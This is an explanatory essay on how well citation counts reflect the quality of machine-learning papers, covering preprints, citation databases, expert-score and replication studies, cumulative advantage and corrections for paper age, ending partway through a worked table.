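# Citation counts as a measure of paper quality in machine learning, and their tilt toward large labs

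## How machine-learning papers are published, cited and judged

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from data. Its researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences and less often in journals, and many also post their papers on arXiv, a free online server that does not require peer review. Readers who have no time to check a paper's proofs or rerun its experiments tend to look at its citation count, which is the number of later papers that list it among their references, and at whether a leading conference accepted it.

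Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018) note in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* that universities and research labs rely on citation metrics when they hire and promote. The usual metric is the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The chairs of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, write that acceptance helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. A student who sorts search results by citations to build a reading list is also using citations as a shortcut for judging papers.

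The number of papers makes the shortcuts hard to avoid. arXiv, which also serves physics and mathematics, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026 (Avasthi, 2026). From 1 October arXiv allowed each submitter only two papers a month, but October still set a record of 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Some of this growth is not useful research. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small group of authors for a large number of low-quality papers.

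The conferences are growing too. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, about a quarter. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026), up from 11,672 in 2025 (AI CERTS, *ICLR Spike Highlights Academic Saturation*). For the 2026 meeting, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each.

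### From preprint to decision

Researchers who finish a paper in May can send it to NeurIPS and immediately post a version with their names on arXiv. The dates in this example come from the 2025 conference and the rules from 2026. The arXiv version is a preprint, a paper made public before peer review or without it. arXiv's volunteer moderators screen preprints but don't referee them, and anyone may cite a preprint as soon as it appears.

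Authors submit papers to the conference without their names. Review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers are not told who wrote a paper and authors are not told who reviewed it. NeurIPS (2026) allows a named preprint to circulate during review, forbids reviewers to search for it, and does not disqualify a reviewer who finds it by accident. Authors who advertise a submission aggressively may be breaking the rules. Anonymity therefore depends partly on trust, since a reviewer who follows the field closely may already have read the preprint.

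For NeurIPS 2025, reviewers worked from 29 May to 2 July. On the 2026 form, each reviewer rates a paper's soundness, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and the paper overall from 1 to 6. The mean of the overall scores is the paper's review score. Authors replied between 24 and 30 July. They may report new results in the reply but cannot revise the paper. Reviewers then talked with the authors until 6 August, and with each other and the area chair until 13 August. The area chair is a researcher who oversees a batch of papers and recommends accepting or rejecting each one. Authors heard the outcome on 18 September.

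The decision came sixteen weeks after reviewing began, and other researchers could cite the preprint throughout. NeurIPS expects them to. It treats arXiv papers the same as published ones when reviewers compare a submission with earlier work, and it asks authors to cite and discuss even "contemporaneous" papers, which for 2026 meant those that appeared online after 1 March.

Papers posted early on arXiv tend to have higher citation counts. Feldman and colleagues counted the citations that 4,392 papers accepted by leading computer-science conferences received in the following calendar year. Papers posted on arXiv before acceptance had 65% more citations than those posted afterwards, after adjusting for the authors' h-index, the conference and the time on arXiv. The researchers lacked exact acceptance dates for some conferences, so they used a cutoff of 28 days after the submission deadline.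 They also had no measure of paper quality. Authors may post their stronger work sooner, and the researchers do not claim that early posting causes the difference.

A rejected paper can keep gathering citations because its preprint stays on arXiv, and the authors can revise it for another conference such as ICLR, whose latest deadline was 25 September 2026. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper and its reviews only if the authors agree, but ICLR publishes every rejected paper with the authors' names, so researchers can follow what happens to both accepted and rejected papers.

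Some influential papers skip this route. AI developers often describe their models in technical reports that they never submit to reviewers. Others submit late. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, posted its paper on the R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and dozens of preprints had built on it by the time *Nature* published a reviewed version that September.

### Who counts the citations

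A citation is an entry in a paper's reference list. To count citations, a database extracts the entries from each list, matches each to the earlier paper it refers to, and adds one to that paper's total. Every database does this differently, so the same paper can have a different count in each.

Research on citations often uses five databases. Google Scholar is a free search engine that covers journal and conference papers, books and theses in many languages. It has no interface for bulk downloads, so *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) relied on data collected page by page over two months. Semantic Scholar is a free service from the Allen Institute for AI. Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier sells by subscription, and its older rival Web of Science are more selective. OpenAlex is free and open, and researchers who need data on thousands of papers often choose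 it.

Citation counts differ between databases partly because the databases cover different papers. *Do Citations and Readership Identify Seminal Publications?* (2018) found that Web of Science had no record of the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues that set off the boom in deep learning. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) compared Google Scholar with Scopus on conference papers about computer systems. Scopus lacked 123 of them, and Google Scholar gave a higher citation count for the vast majority of the other 1,965. OpenAlex also drops references to documents it does not index, whereas Scopus keeps them. For the same 16.8 million publications, OpenAlex held 586 million references and Scopus 727 million, according to a comparison reported in *OpenAlex* (2025).

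How a database treats versions of a paper can matter far more. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports 206,819 citations on Google Scholar and 6,466 on OpenAlex for "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google Scholar tends to pool the citations of a preprint and its published versions, while OpenAlex keeps a separate record for each. Separate records can also make one piece of work look like two. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes this problem for work that appears both at a conference and in a journal.

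Differences in citation totals matter less if databases rank papers in the same order, and in most fields they nearly do. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) cites a comparison of 252 subject categories in which Google Scholar ranked papers in almost the same order as Scopus and Web of Science. Li and colleagues likewise argue that OpenAlex's low totals do little harm to relative rankings. That is safe to assume only if OpenAlex undercounts every paper to about the same degree, and a 32-fold gap for one famous paper is a reason for doubt. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) checked 42,255 papers from companies and found that Semantic Scholar's counts were 1.9 times as high as OpenAlex's on average, with a median of 1.4. The gap also differed between companies, so the choice of database alone could change which lab ranks higher.

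### Good, useful and popular

A paper can be good in several ways. The guidelines that NeurIPS gives its reviewers separate four, and together they make up what "quality" means from here on:

- Soundness: proofs or experiments support the claims, and the methods suit the question. (NeurIPS uses the word "quality" for this part alone.)
- Clarity: an expert could reproduce the results from the text.
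- Originality: the work offers new insight, which need not mean a new method.
- Significance: other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them.

The ICLR chairs reduce the list to correctness and significance. They consider correctness mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, and significance entirely subjective.

Impact and popularity depend on what other people do after the paper appears. Impact is the change a paper brings about in later research or in products, and popularity is the attention it gets. A dataset full of wrong labels may have great impact despite its poor soundness if it becomes the standard test in its area, while a correct and original proof may have no impact because nobody reads it. A citation records that somebody mentioned the paper, so citation counts measure popularity directly and impact roughly. Citations should also track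 significance to some degree, since significance is in effect a forecast of impact. There is no similar reason to expect them to track soundness, so a study that finds that citations correlate with "quality" may have found only that they correlate with significance.

### Signal, noise and bias

A measure is a signal of quality if knowing it changes the probability that a paper is good. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 papers are good, and that 12 of those 20 get more than fifty citations within two years, as do 16 of the other 80. A paper picked at random has a 20% chance of being good. The chance is 43% (12 in 28) for a paper picked from those with more than fifty citations, and 11% (8 in 72) for one picked from the rest. The citation count is therefore a signal of quality, even though most of the highly cited papers in this example are not good.

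As a measure of quality, a citation count can contain both noise and bias. Noise has no consistent direction. It arises, for example, when a paper happens to come out in the same week as a very similar one or draws an unusually harsh reviewer, and it tends to cancel out over many papers. Bias leans the same way each time. If a famous name doubled the citations of any paper that carried it, averaging over fifty of that group's papers would make the estimate look more precise, but the average would be just as inflated as the count for a single paper.

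Researchers use correlation to describe how closely two measures agree. It ranges from −1, where one measure falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to +1, where both rise together in a straight line. Middling values are easy to overrate. If two papers are picked at random, the one with the higher review score also has more citations half the time at a correlation of 0, about 60% of the time at 0.3, and about 67% at 0.5, provided that both measures follow a bell curve. A rank correlation compares only the order of the papers, not how far apart their values are. Neither kind of correlation establishes causation.

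Raw citation counts are heavily skewed. In Feldman and colleagues' data, the vast majority of papers had fewer than 20 citations in the year after the conference, while a handful of papers in the field have more than 100,000 in total. A few such papers can distort an average. If 99 papers have 10 citations each and one has 200,000, the mean is about 2,010. Researchers therefore often replace a count c with log10(1 + c), which turns 0 citations into 0, 9 into 1, 99 into 2 and 999 into 3. The 1 is added because zero has no logarithm. Averaging the hundred papers on this scale and converting back gives about 11 citations, close to the typical paper's 10.

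The logarithm also suits citation counts because the influences on them seem to multiply. The 65% in the preprint study is a factor of 1.65, or about 6 extra citations for a paper with 10 and 650 for a paper with 1,000. On the log scale, both are steps of roughly 0.2. However, the scale plays down the extremes. The step from 10,000 to 100,000 citations is the same size as the step from 10 to 100, so a study of who collects most of a field's citations should also use the raw numbers.

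### Large labs and the two questions

Here, a large lab means a research group at a big technology company or a leading AI developer, such as Google, Microsoft, Alibaba or OpenAI. Researchers identify a large lab's papers by affiliation or by funding. Li and colleagues used affiliation, the employer listed under each author's name, and found that Google Research was the most frequent industry partner in both computer vision and language processing. Other researchers use the funding that authors acknowledge. NeurIPS requires a funding statement that covers grants, donated hardware and cloud computing, but only in the final version of an accepted paper, so reviewers never see it. Classifying papers by affiliation misses a university team that relies on a company's grant, while classifying them by funding puts a professor with one donated processor in the same group as a company's own staff.

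Papers from large labs collect more citations than other papers. These labs may hire better researchers, run experiments nobody else can afford, or release models that thousands of people use and cite, so the gap alone is not evidence of bias. Testing for bias requires comparing their papers with equally good papers from elsewhere, then estimating how much of any surplus in citations comes from publicity or a well-known name.

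Conference acceptance could well be a less biased measure of paper quality than citation counts, but a noisier one. Reviewers see no names on the submission, which should limit the influence of a famous lab. But acceptance depends on a few people reading against a deadline, and they often disagree, whereas a citation count adds up the choices of many authors over years. Which measure is worse depends on how large the bias and the noise are.

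## Why authors cite a paper and what that says about its quality

Suppose a team writes a paper about a new image classifier. They cite the training method they built on, the software and pretrained model they used, and the five rival classifiers in their results table. They also cite a dozen papers as background in the introduction, and another to criticise its experiments. During review, a referee asks for two more references, and the team adds them to be safe. Every paper on the list gains one citation, including the one they criticised.

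Researchers who study citation disagree about how much it matters that authors cite for mixed reasons. The sociologist Robert Merton saw citations as acknowledgements of intellectual debt, which would make the count a measure of how often a paper has proved useful. Others see citing largely as persuasion, where authors cite well-known experts to lend weight to their claims. In *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) describe the usual defence of citation counts, which is that citations made for poor reasons average out over large numbers of papers. That works if such citations fall randomly across papers, but not if famous papers attract more than their share because readers recognise the name.

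### A survey of citing authors

The most direct way to find out why authors cite a paper is to ask them. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) did this in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, covering 15 fields from biochemistry to linguistics. Computer science was not included, and the closest fields were electrical engineering and telecommunications.

In each field the researchers took papers published in 2000, 2005 and 2010 and ranked each year's papers by the citations they had received up to 2015. They drew five papers at random from every percentile of the ranking, then five papers from 2015 that cited each of those. Sampling by percentile matters because a plain random sample of citations would consist mostly of citations to famous papers. In early 2018 they emailed 63,049 authors and asked each about two references in their own paper. The 9,380 completed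 surveys covered 17,154 references.

Authors rated how much each reference had influenced their research choices, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it had motivated the whole project). A 2 meant that the reference had affected a small part of the paper, such as a sentence in the discussion. After the researchers removed self-citations, 54% of references scored 1 or 2, so most had little influence on the papers that cited them. About 18% scored 4 or 5, which the researchers call major influence.

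Citations to highly cited papers were more likely to mark a major influence than the persuasion theory would predict. The researchers compared references rated by the same author, so that a generous rater could not distort the result. They estimated that a citation had a 6.2% chance of marking a major influence if the cited paper had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000, and 20.6% if it had 10,000. Citation counts therefore understate how much famous papers shaped later work. Most papers have fewer than about 100 citations, and in that range the chance hardly varied in many fields, so the count is a reasonable stand-in for influence there.

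These differences are small. A tenfold increase in citations was associated with a rise of only about 0.13 points on the five-point scale, and even at 10,000 citations, roughly four in five new citations did not reflect a major influence. The answers are also self-reports from the 15% of authors who finished the survey, given about three years after the citing paper came out.

Authors' opinions of a reference also varied with when they found it. In *Status drives how we cite* (2020), a preprint on the same survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues report that authors had found about 58% of their references before the project began or in its early stages. Authors knew these papers better and thought more highly of them than of papers they found while drafting. They gave the lowest quality ratings to references they found during peer review, which is consistent with the suspicion that authors add some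 of these to satisfy a referee.

Highly cited papers have more influence per citation, perhaps because they are better, or perhaps because the high count itself persuades researchers to read them more carefully. To separate these explanations, the researchers showed the reference's citation count and its rank in its field on a random 15% of the survey questionnaires, before the citing author rated its quality. Seeing the count lowered the rating of overall quality by about 3 percentile points for papers in the bottom half of the ranking, but made no substantial difference for papers in the top half.

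The effect is modest, and Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that real differences in quality remain the main reason for the pattern. They also regard the effect as a lower bound, since the respondents had already cited these papers and many probably knew roughly how popular they were. The experiment suggests a problem with testing citation counts against expert opinion, because experts who know a paper's count may partly base their opinions on it.

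### Citation counts and expert scores

The largest such test uses the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which the UK uses to distribute about £2 billion of university research funding a year. For the 2021 round, more than 1,000 experts on 34 subject panels scored published work. At least two of them read each item and gave it an overall score for originality, significance and rigour, from one star to four stars ("world-leading"). Before the individual scores were deleted for legal reasons, Thelwall and colleagues got access to provisional ones and matched them with citations for 87,739 journal articles from 2014 to 2018.

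Raw counts would have been unfair to young articles and to fields with short reference lists. The researchers therefore gave an article with c citations the score

s = ln(1 + c) / m,

where m is the average of ln(1 + c) over all articles from the same field and year. A score of 1 is the world average. If m is 2.4, an article needs 10 citations to score 1 and 120 to score 2.

Thelwall and colleagues found a positive correlation between this score and the experts' stars in all 34 subjects, ranging from 0.02 to 0.57. Correlations were highest in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, lowest in the arts and humanities, and mostly in between in engineering and the social sciences. Chemistry reached 0.57 and mathematics 0.35. At a correlation slightly below that of mathematics, the better-rated of two papers has more citations about 60% of the time.

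Computer science was one of the 34 subjects, and its correlation was positive and statistically distinguishable from zero, as in every subject except classics and theology. But the comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning than about most sciences, because it covers only journal articles and machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Conference review scores match the field more closely.

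The researchers took the 25 articles with the highest citation scores in each subject, and in no subject had the experts given the top score of four stars to all 25. In most subjects, an extremely highly cited article was more likely than not to get fewer than four stars.

Citations agree much more closely with expert scores when both are averaged over many papers. Thelwall and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the ranking of UK departments by citations correlated with their ranking by expert score at 0.9 in psychology and 0.7 in genetics. We would expect this if much of the disagreement on single papers is noise. But the rankings would also agree if experts and citing authors both favoured well-known departments, regardless of the quality of their papers.

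The REF's correlations are hard to interpret because some features of the exercise weaken them and others strengthen them. Universities submitted what their researchers considered their best work, and a narrow range of quality usually weakens a correlation. Each expert also had about 370 items to score in roughly a year, often outside their specialism, which adds noise and weakens the correlations further. However, the experts read published articles with the names and the journal in view, and 11 panels could consult citation data when two assessors disagreed, which strengthens the correlations. I would guess that the weakening effects are larger, but the data are not enough to tell.

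The stars also merge originality, significance and rigour into one number, so a correlation with the total could come from any of the three. Kousha and Thelwall warn in their review, *Factors associating with or predicting more cited or higher quality journal articles* (2023), that the overall figures may hide the fact that citations mainly reflect impact and, to a lesser extent, soundness and originality. They take this point from Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*. Nobody can observe quality itself, which Traag (2025) considers a fundamental difficulty in research evaluation. Researchers can, however, observe one part of it by repeating a study and seeing whether the result holds.

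### Do sound papers get more citations?

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined 80 papers from psychology journals, economics journals, *Nature* and *Science*. Other teams had already repeated an experiment from each paper with new participants. A paper counted as replicable if the new experiment produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Papers that failed this test had, on average, 153 more citations than those that passed, or about 16 more a year.

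Specialists had also bet on the outcomes before the experiments were repeated, and their predictions were accurate. The papers they expected to fail had more citations too, so researchers apparently cited work that experts in their field doubted. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers relax their standards when a result is interesting, and that interesting results attract citations, but they acknowledge that they cannot test this with their data.

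In the machine learning paper *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) objected to the Poisson regression behind Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's finding. Such a regression assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but in these data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. A mismatch that large can make a chance difference look real. However, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used robust standard errors, which partly account for the problem and so weaken the objection.

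The choice of papers may matter more. Raff could not work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had arrived at 80 papers, so he analysed all 139 in their data. The extra 59 match the number of psychology replications that they had set aside because nobody had run a betting market on them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that their result holds when they add most of these papers, but concede that the gap within psychology alone is small and not significant. The papers that failed to replicate did not have more citations in any of Raff's six reanalyses. When he let the relationship between citations and replication differ by field, he found none in psychology, economics or social science, while in medicine the papers that replicated had more citations.

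A much larger study also found little connection in either direction. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) used software to recalculate the statistics in 45,144 articles from the behavioural and brain sciences. About one article in eight contained an error that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Those articles averaged 52 citations, against 47 for the rest, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for factors such as the year and the number of tests. Citation counts also did not help predict which of 190 attempts to replicate published findings had succeeded, as 80 did.

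People can predict replication better by reading the papers than by counting citations. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences replicated, and the best human forecasts of whether a paper would replicate were right 76% to 78% of the time. A careful reader can therefore find signs of unsoundness in the text that citation counts in these fields mostly don't reflect.

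Citation counts are also slow to reflect failed replications, and a refuted paper keeps most of its citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and those that replicated after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers and did find a decline, but it averaged only 14% over 14 years.

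Machine learning may be different. In 2019, before large language models came to dominate the field, Raff documented attempts to reproduce the experiments in a set of machine-learning papers. In a separate analysis of those papers, he found that the ones that reproduced gathered citations faster than those that did not. Papers whose authors had released their code also gathered citations faster. One plausible reason is that machine-learning researchers often have to get a method running before they can build on it or compare against it, whereas a psychologist can cite an experiment without repeating it.

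*Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found similar evidence in systems biology, where researchers simulate living processes on a computer. Among models published from 2013 to 2020, the reproducible ones averaged 3.4 more citations than the others, or about 30% more.

Raff's result is weak support for trusting citation counts today. He chose many of the papers because they interested him, so they are not a representative sample of the field. Cause and effect are also unclear, since a paper that explains its method well is easier both to reproduce and to use. A failed reproduction may mean only that the paper left out a detail, and its result could still be correct.

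### Ideas too familiar to cite

All of these studies start from papers whose citations could be counted, and the survey asked only about works in a reference list, so none of them captures influence that leaves no citation. Merton called one form of this "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that authors use it without naming its source. For example, nearly all neural networks learn by some version of gradient descent, which the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described in 1847, but papers that use it hardly ever cite him.

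The effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10,000 papers use an old idea and 5% of them cite its source, while 1,000 papers use a recent dataset and 90% cite it. The dataset's paper gets 900 citations and the idea's gets 500, although ten times as many papers use the idea. Authors may also cite a textbook or a recent survey instead of the original paper.

This hardly matters when choosing among papers from the last two years, because few ideas become common knowledge that quickly. It matters more to a historian, or to a funder who uses citations to judge whether theoretical work proved useful decades later.

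### Which parts of quality a count can reflect

The survey of citing authors is rare in measuring parts of quality separately. Respondents who did not see citation counts rated papers in the more cited half of their field and year 4.5 percentile points higher for significance than papers in the less cited half, 4.0 points higher for novelty, and 3.1 points higher for validity. This order is consistent with citations mainly tracking significance, but the estimates are too close together to confirm the order, and all three gaps are small.

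The evidence best supports citations as a measure of significance, provided that significance means usefulness to other researchers. Authors report that highly cited papers influenced them more, and expert scores rise with citations in every field. The evidence for citations as a measure of originality is weaker. A new idea may attract citations, but they go to whichever paper people associate with it, and researchers eventually stop citing a source for the most successful ideas.

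Clarity probably increases a paper's citation count, at least where other researchers need to rerun the work. Raff's result is evidence about clarity as much as soundness, because a paper has to be clear before anyone can reproduce it from the text. In the behavioural sciences, citation counts are almost useless for judging whether a paper is sound. They may be of some use in machine learning, but the direct evidence is one researcher's attempts to reproduce papers he had largely picked himself.

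## How citation counts grow in a fast-moving field

Most of the papers in those studies had been out for years before anyone analysed their citations, but readers of machine-learning papers often look at the count when a paper is only a few months old. At that age, the count depends heavily on when the paper came out, how fashionable its topic is, and how quickly the database picks up new work.

### From posting to decline

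Suppose a team posts a preprint about a new training method in early May, just before the NeurIPS deadline. In the first weeks, people find it through arXiv's daily listings, colleagues, or the team's own publicity. The earliest citations come from researchers who are finishing similar work and add a sentence about the new method. Researchers who want to build on it need a few months to run experiments, and many aim for a conference deadline, so their papers appear at about the same time. If 200 teams use the method in papers for ICLR's late September deadline, and half also post preprints, the citation count rises by about 100 within weeks, compared with ten over the whole summer. It jumps again after later deadlines. Eventually somebody publishes a better method, researchers compare their work with that one instead, and citations to the May preprint dwindle.

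AI papers now gather citations faster than they used to. Li and colleagues studied papers with at least 25 citations from 13 AI conferences. The average time to reach 25 citations fell from about 1,150 days for the oldest papers to about 700 for the newest. Among the top fifth of computer-vision papers, the time to reach 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 400 between 2010 and 2019. The researchers credit preprints and shared code. Some of the change may be an artefact, though, because the average included slow papers from 2005 but left out those from 2022 that had not yet reached 25 citations.

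Machine-learning papers cite fairly recent work, though less so than the field's reputation suggests. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) found that machine-learning references were 9.6 years old on average, compared with 11.5 in mathematics and 14.9 in history. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that the share of references more than ten years old has fallen since 2015, and that industry-funded papers favour recent work more than unfunded ones do.

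### Cumulative advantage

A paper with many citations is easier to find, since it appears in more reference lists and ranks higher in search results sorted by citations. It may therefore attract more citations because it already has some, which is called cumulative advantage. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a simple rule, which Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, sets out in a general form. The probability that the next citation goes to a particular paper is proportional to

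c + a,

where c is the number of citations the paper already has and a is a positive constant. Without the constant, a paper with no citations could never get its first.

Take two equally good papers, one with 10 early citations and the other with none, and let a = 1. If the next citation goes to one of the two, the probability that the first paper gets it is

(10 + 1) / [(10 + 1) + (0 + 1)] = 11/12, or about 92%.

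The first paper's expected share of all later citations is also 11/12. If it gets the next citation, which has probability 11/12, its chance of getting the one after that rises to 12/13. If it doesn't, its chance falls to 11/13. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these chances average 143/156, or 11/12, and the same holds at every later step. Out of the next 120 citations, we would expect the first paper to get 110 and the second 10, which would widen the gap between two equally good papers from 10 citations to 110. In the long run, the second paper has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting more than half of the later citations.

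The size of the advantage depends on *a*. Newman fitted the rule to 2,407 papers on network science and estimated *a* at about 6.4, which would give the first paper a 72% chance of the next citation. If *a* were 100, the chance would be 52%, so the early citations would hardly matter.

The strength of cumulative advantage is hard to measure from citation data. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, points out that highly cited papers would also gain more new citations if they were simply more useful. Suppose one paper receives five citations a month and another receives one, and no author looks at citation counts. After a year they have 60 and 12, and in the second year they gain another 60 and 12. The paper with more citations gains more, as cumulative advantage predicts, but its earlier citations did not cause the later ones. Traag still finds some cumulative advantage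 plausible, because researchers report finding papers through other papers' reference lists, and experiments outside science have shown that early success can lead to more success.

Some models include both explanations. In one that Traag describes, a paper's citation rate is proportional to the product of its appeal, its citations so far, and a factor that shrinks as the paper ages. The shrinking factor lets the model reproduce a rise and then a decline in the citation rate, which Price's rule alone does not. The expected final total depends only on the paper's appeal, but appeal here means whatever makes people cite the paper, which could include a famous author as well as a good idea.

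### Growing fields and fashionable topics

Papers also gain citations when their field grows. Suppose 1,000 papers come out in one year, and each paper published the next year cites ten of them. If the field stays the same size, the original papers get 10,000 citations, or ten each. If the field doubles, they get twenty each without being any better. Huang (2026) reports in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* that ICLR received 489 submissions in 2017, less than a twentieth of the number in 2025. Because of this growth, raw citation counts from different years are not comparable.

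Growth can also make older papers fade faster, because there is more recent work to cite. Traag describes studies in which citations decayed faster in recent decades, but at a steady rate when researchers measured time by the number of papers published instead of in years. Researchers disagree about whether growth explains the shift toward citing recent work in language processing. According to Wahle and colleagues, Nguyen and Eger (2024) argue that it does in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, a study of about 300,000 arXiv papers from 15 fields. Wahle and colleagues found that the age of references in language processing had fallen 12.8% from its peak, or 10.4% after adjusting for the number of papers. But they adjusted by dividing the age by the logarithm of the number of papers, a crude correction, so growth could explain more of the fall than their figures suggest.

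Topics within a field can grow much faster than the field itself. Huang sorted ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 into 113 topics and picked out papers whose topic at least doubled its share of the conference in the following years. About 8.5% of papers qualified, and Huang reports that topic shares grew 7.55-fold after them, compared with other papers from the same year. This figure shows how much luck there can be in choosing a topic, but because the papers were selected for their topics' rapid growth, it is not evidence that they started the trend.

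Being early in a growing topic is especially valuable, because authors need to cite something and have few papers to choose from. Under Price's rule, a paper's expected number of citations is

a × (t^(−b) − 1),

where t is the fraction of the topic's papers that were out when it appeared, and b depends on a and on the length of reference lists. With Newman's values for network science (a = 6.4 and b = 0.78), a paper that appeared when 1% of the topic's papers were out can expect about 230 citations, and one that appeared halfway through can expect about 5. Nothing in the formula refers to quality. In the real data, the first tenth of papers averaged 101 citations and the next tenth 26. Pioneers may deserve much of this credit, and the pattern is not universal. Newman found no such advantage for early papers on adult neural stem cells, probably because they belonged to a larger field that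 already existed.

Newcomers seem to have a harder time in very large fields. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share of the least-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%.

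The list of leading papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers kept getting about as many citations each year, while those just outside the top 1% got about 17% fewer each year. New papers were less likely ever to reach the top 0.1%, and the few that did typically got there in less than a year, compared with nine years in a small field. New papers apparently no longer reached the top by slowly building up citations through cumulative advantage.

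Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too many papers to read rely on well-known ones, and that new ideas arriving together crowd each other out. They acknowledge that their data cannot rule out other causes, such as fields maturing as they grow, although field size still mattered after they adjusted for time. Their data came from Web of Science and ended before most of the growth in machine learning, so applying the result to the field today is an extrapolation. But NeurIPS and ICLR alone now receive more than 40,000 submissions a year, which puts machine learning in the range where the effect was strong.

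### Why early counts mislead

Most papers have few or no citations in their first months, whatever their quality. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, found that 128 of the 147 papers from 2025 were still uncited in May 2026, as were 41 of the 116 from 2024. Among papers at least three years old, the uncited share settled at around 12%, so many of the zeros for recent papers are temporary.

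Small counts are also noisy. If we expect one paper to have 4 citations by a certain date and another to have 2, and citations arrive independently, the second paper will tie or lead about 27% of the time. With expected counts of 40 and 20, this happens less than 1% of the time. Cumulative advantage would make the problem worse, since an early lead gained by chance could then attract more citations.

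Databases also add errors because they take time to index new papers and match their references. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) show how much this can matter. They had language models score 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and tested whether the models' scores or the human reviewers' scores agreed better with later citations.

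In Huang and Zhou's first citation data, from March 2026, the rank correlation between human scores and citations was only 0.189. One of the AI methods, in which a model compares papers in pairs and ranks them the way chess players are ranked, reached 0.201. Huang and Zhou concluded that the AI method was about as good as human reviewers at predicting citations. In August they collected citations again from a different source, Semantic Scholar. The correlation rose to 0.568 for human reviewers but only to 0.308 for the AI method.

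The five extra months account for little of the difference between the two sources. Semantic Scholar dates each citing paper, so the researchers could exclude citations made after 29 March. For the 123 papers in both collections, the first source listed 57% as uncited, with a median of 0 citations. Semantic Scholar listed 8% as uncited by the same date, with a median of 11. Of the 70 papers that the first source listed as uncited, 60 had been cited by then. With the March cutoff, the correlation for human reviewers was 0.564, almost the same as with the August data.

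The higher correlation is also limited because it rests on 126 papers that had at least one citation and a DOI, a permanent identifier that many preprints and rejected papers lacked in this data. The researchers had also chosen papers evenly across the range of review scores, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample. The comparison between the two databases is more reliable because it uses the same papers and cutoff. A paper may also be missing from a database. Huang could match only 77% of ICLR submissions to a Semantic Scholar record, and the missing ones were mostly rejected papers that never appeared on arXiv. Recording them as having zero citations would confuse missing data with a lack of interest.

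### Citations per month and the field-year percentile

The simplest correction for age is to divide by it. A paper with c citations that has been public for m months has

citations per month = c / m.

The field-year percentile compares a paper with others on the same topic from the same year, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the group contains N papers, of which L have fewer citations than this one and E others have exactly as many, then

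percentile = 100 × (L + E/2) / (N − 1).

The table applies both to four invented papers, with citations counted on 1 December 2026 and no ties.

| Paper | Topic | Posted | Citations | Citations per month | Others in group with fewer citations | Field-year percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI agents | 1 January 2025 | 46 | 46/23 = 2.0 | 280 of 400 | 70 |
| B | AI agents | 1 November 2025 | 39 | 39/13 = 3.0 | 264 of 400 | 66 |
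| C | Learning theory | 1 January 2025 | 23 | 23/23 = 1.0 | 95 of 100 | 95 |
| D | AI agents | 1 October 2026 | 8 | 8/2 = 4.0 | 255 of 300 | 85 |

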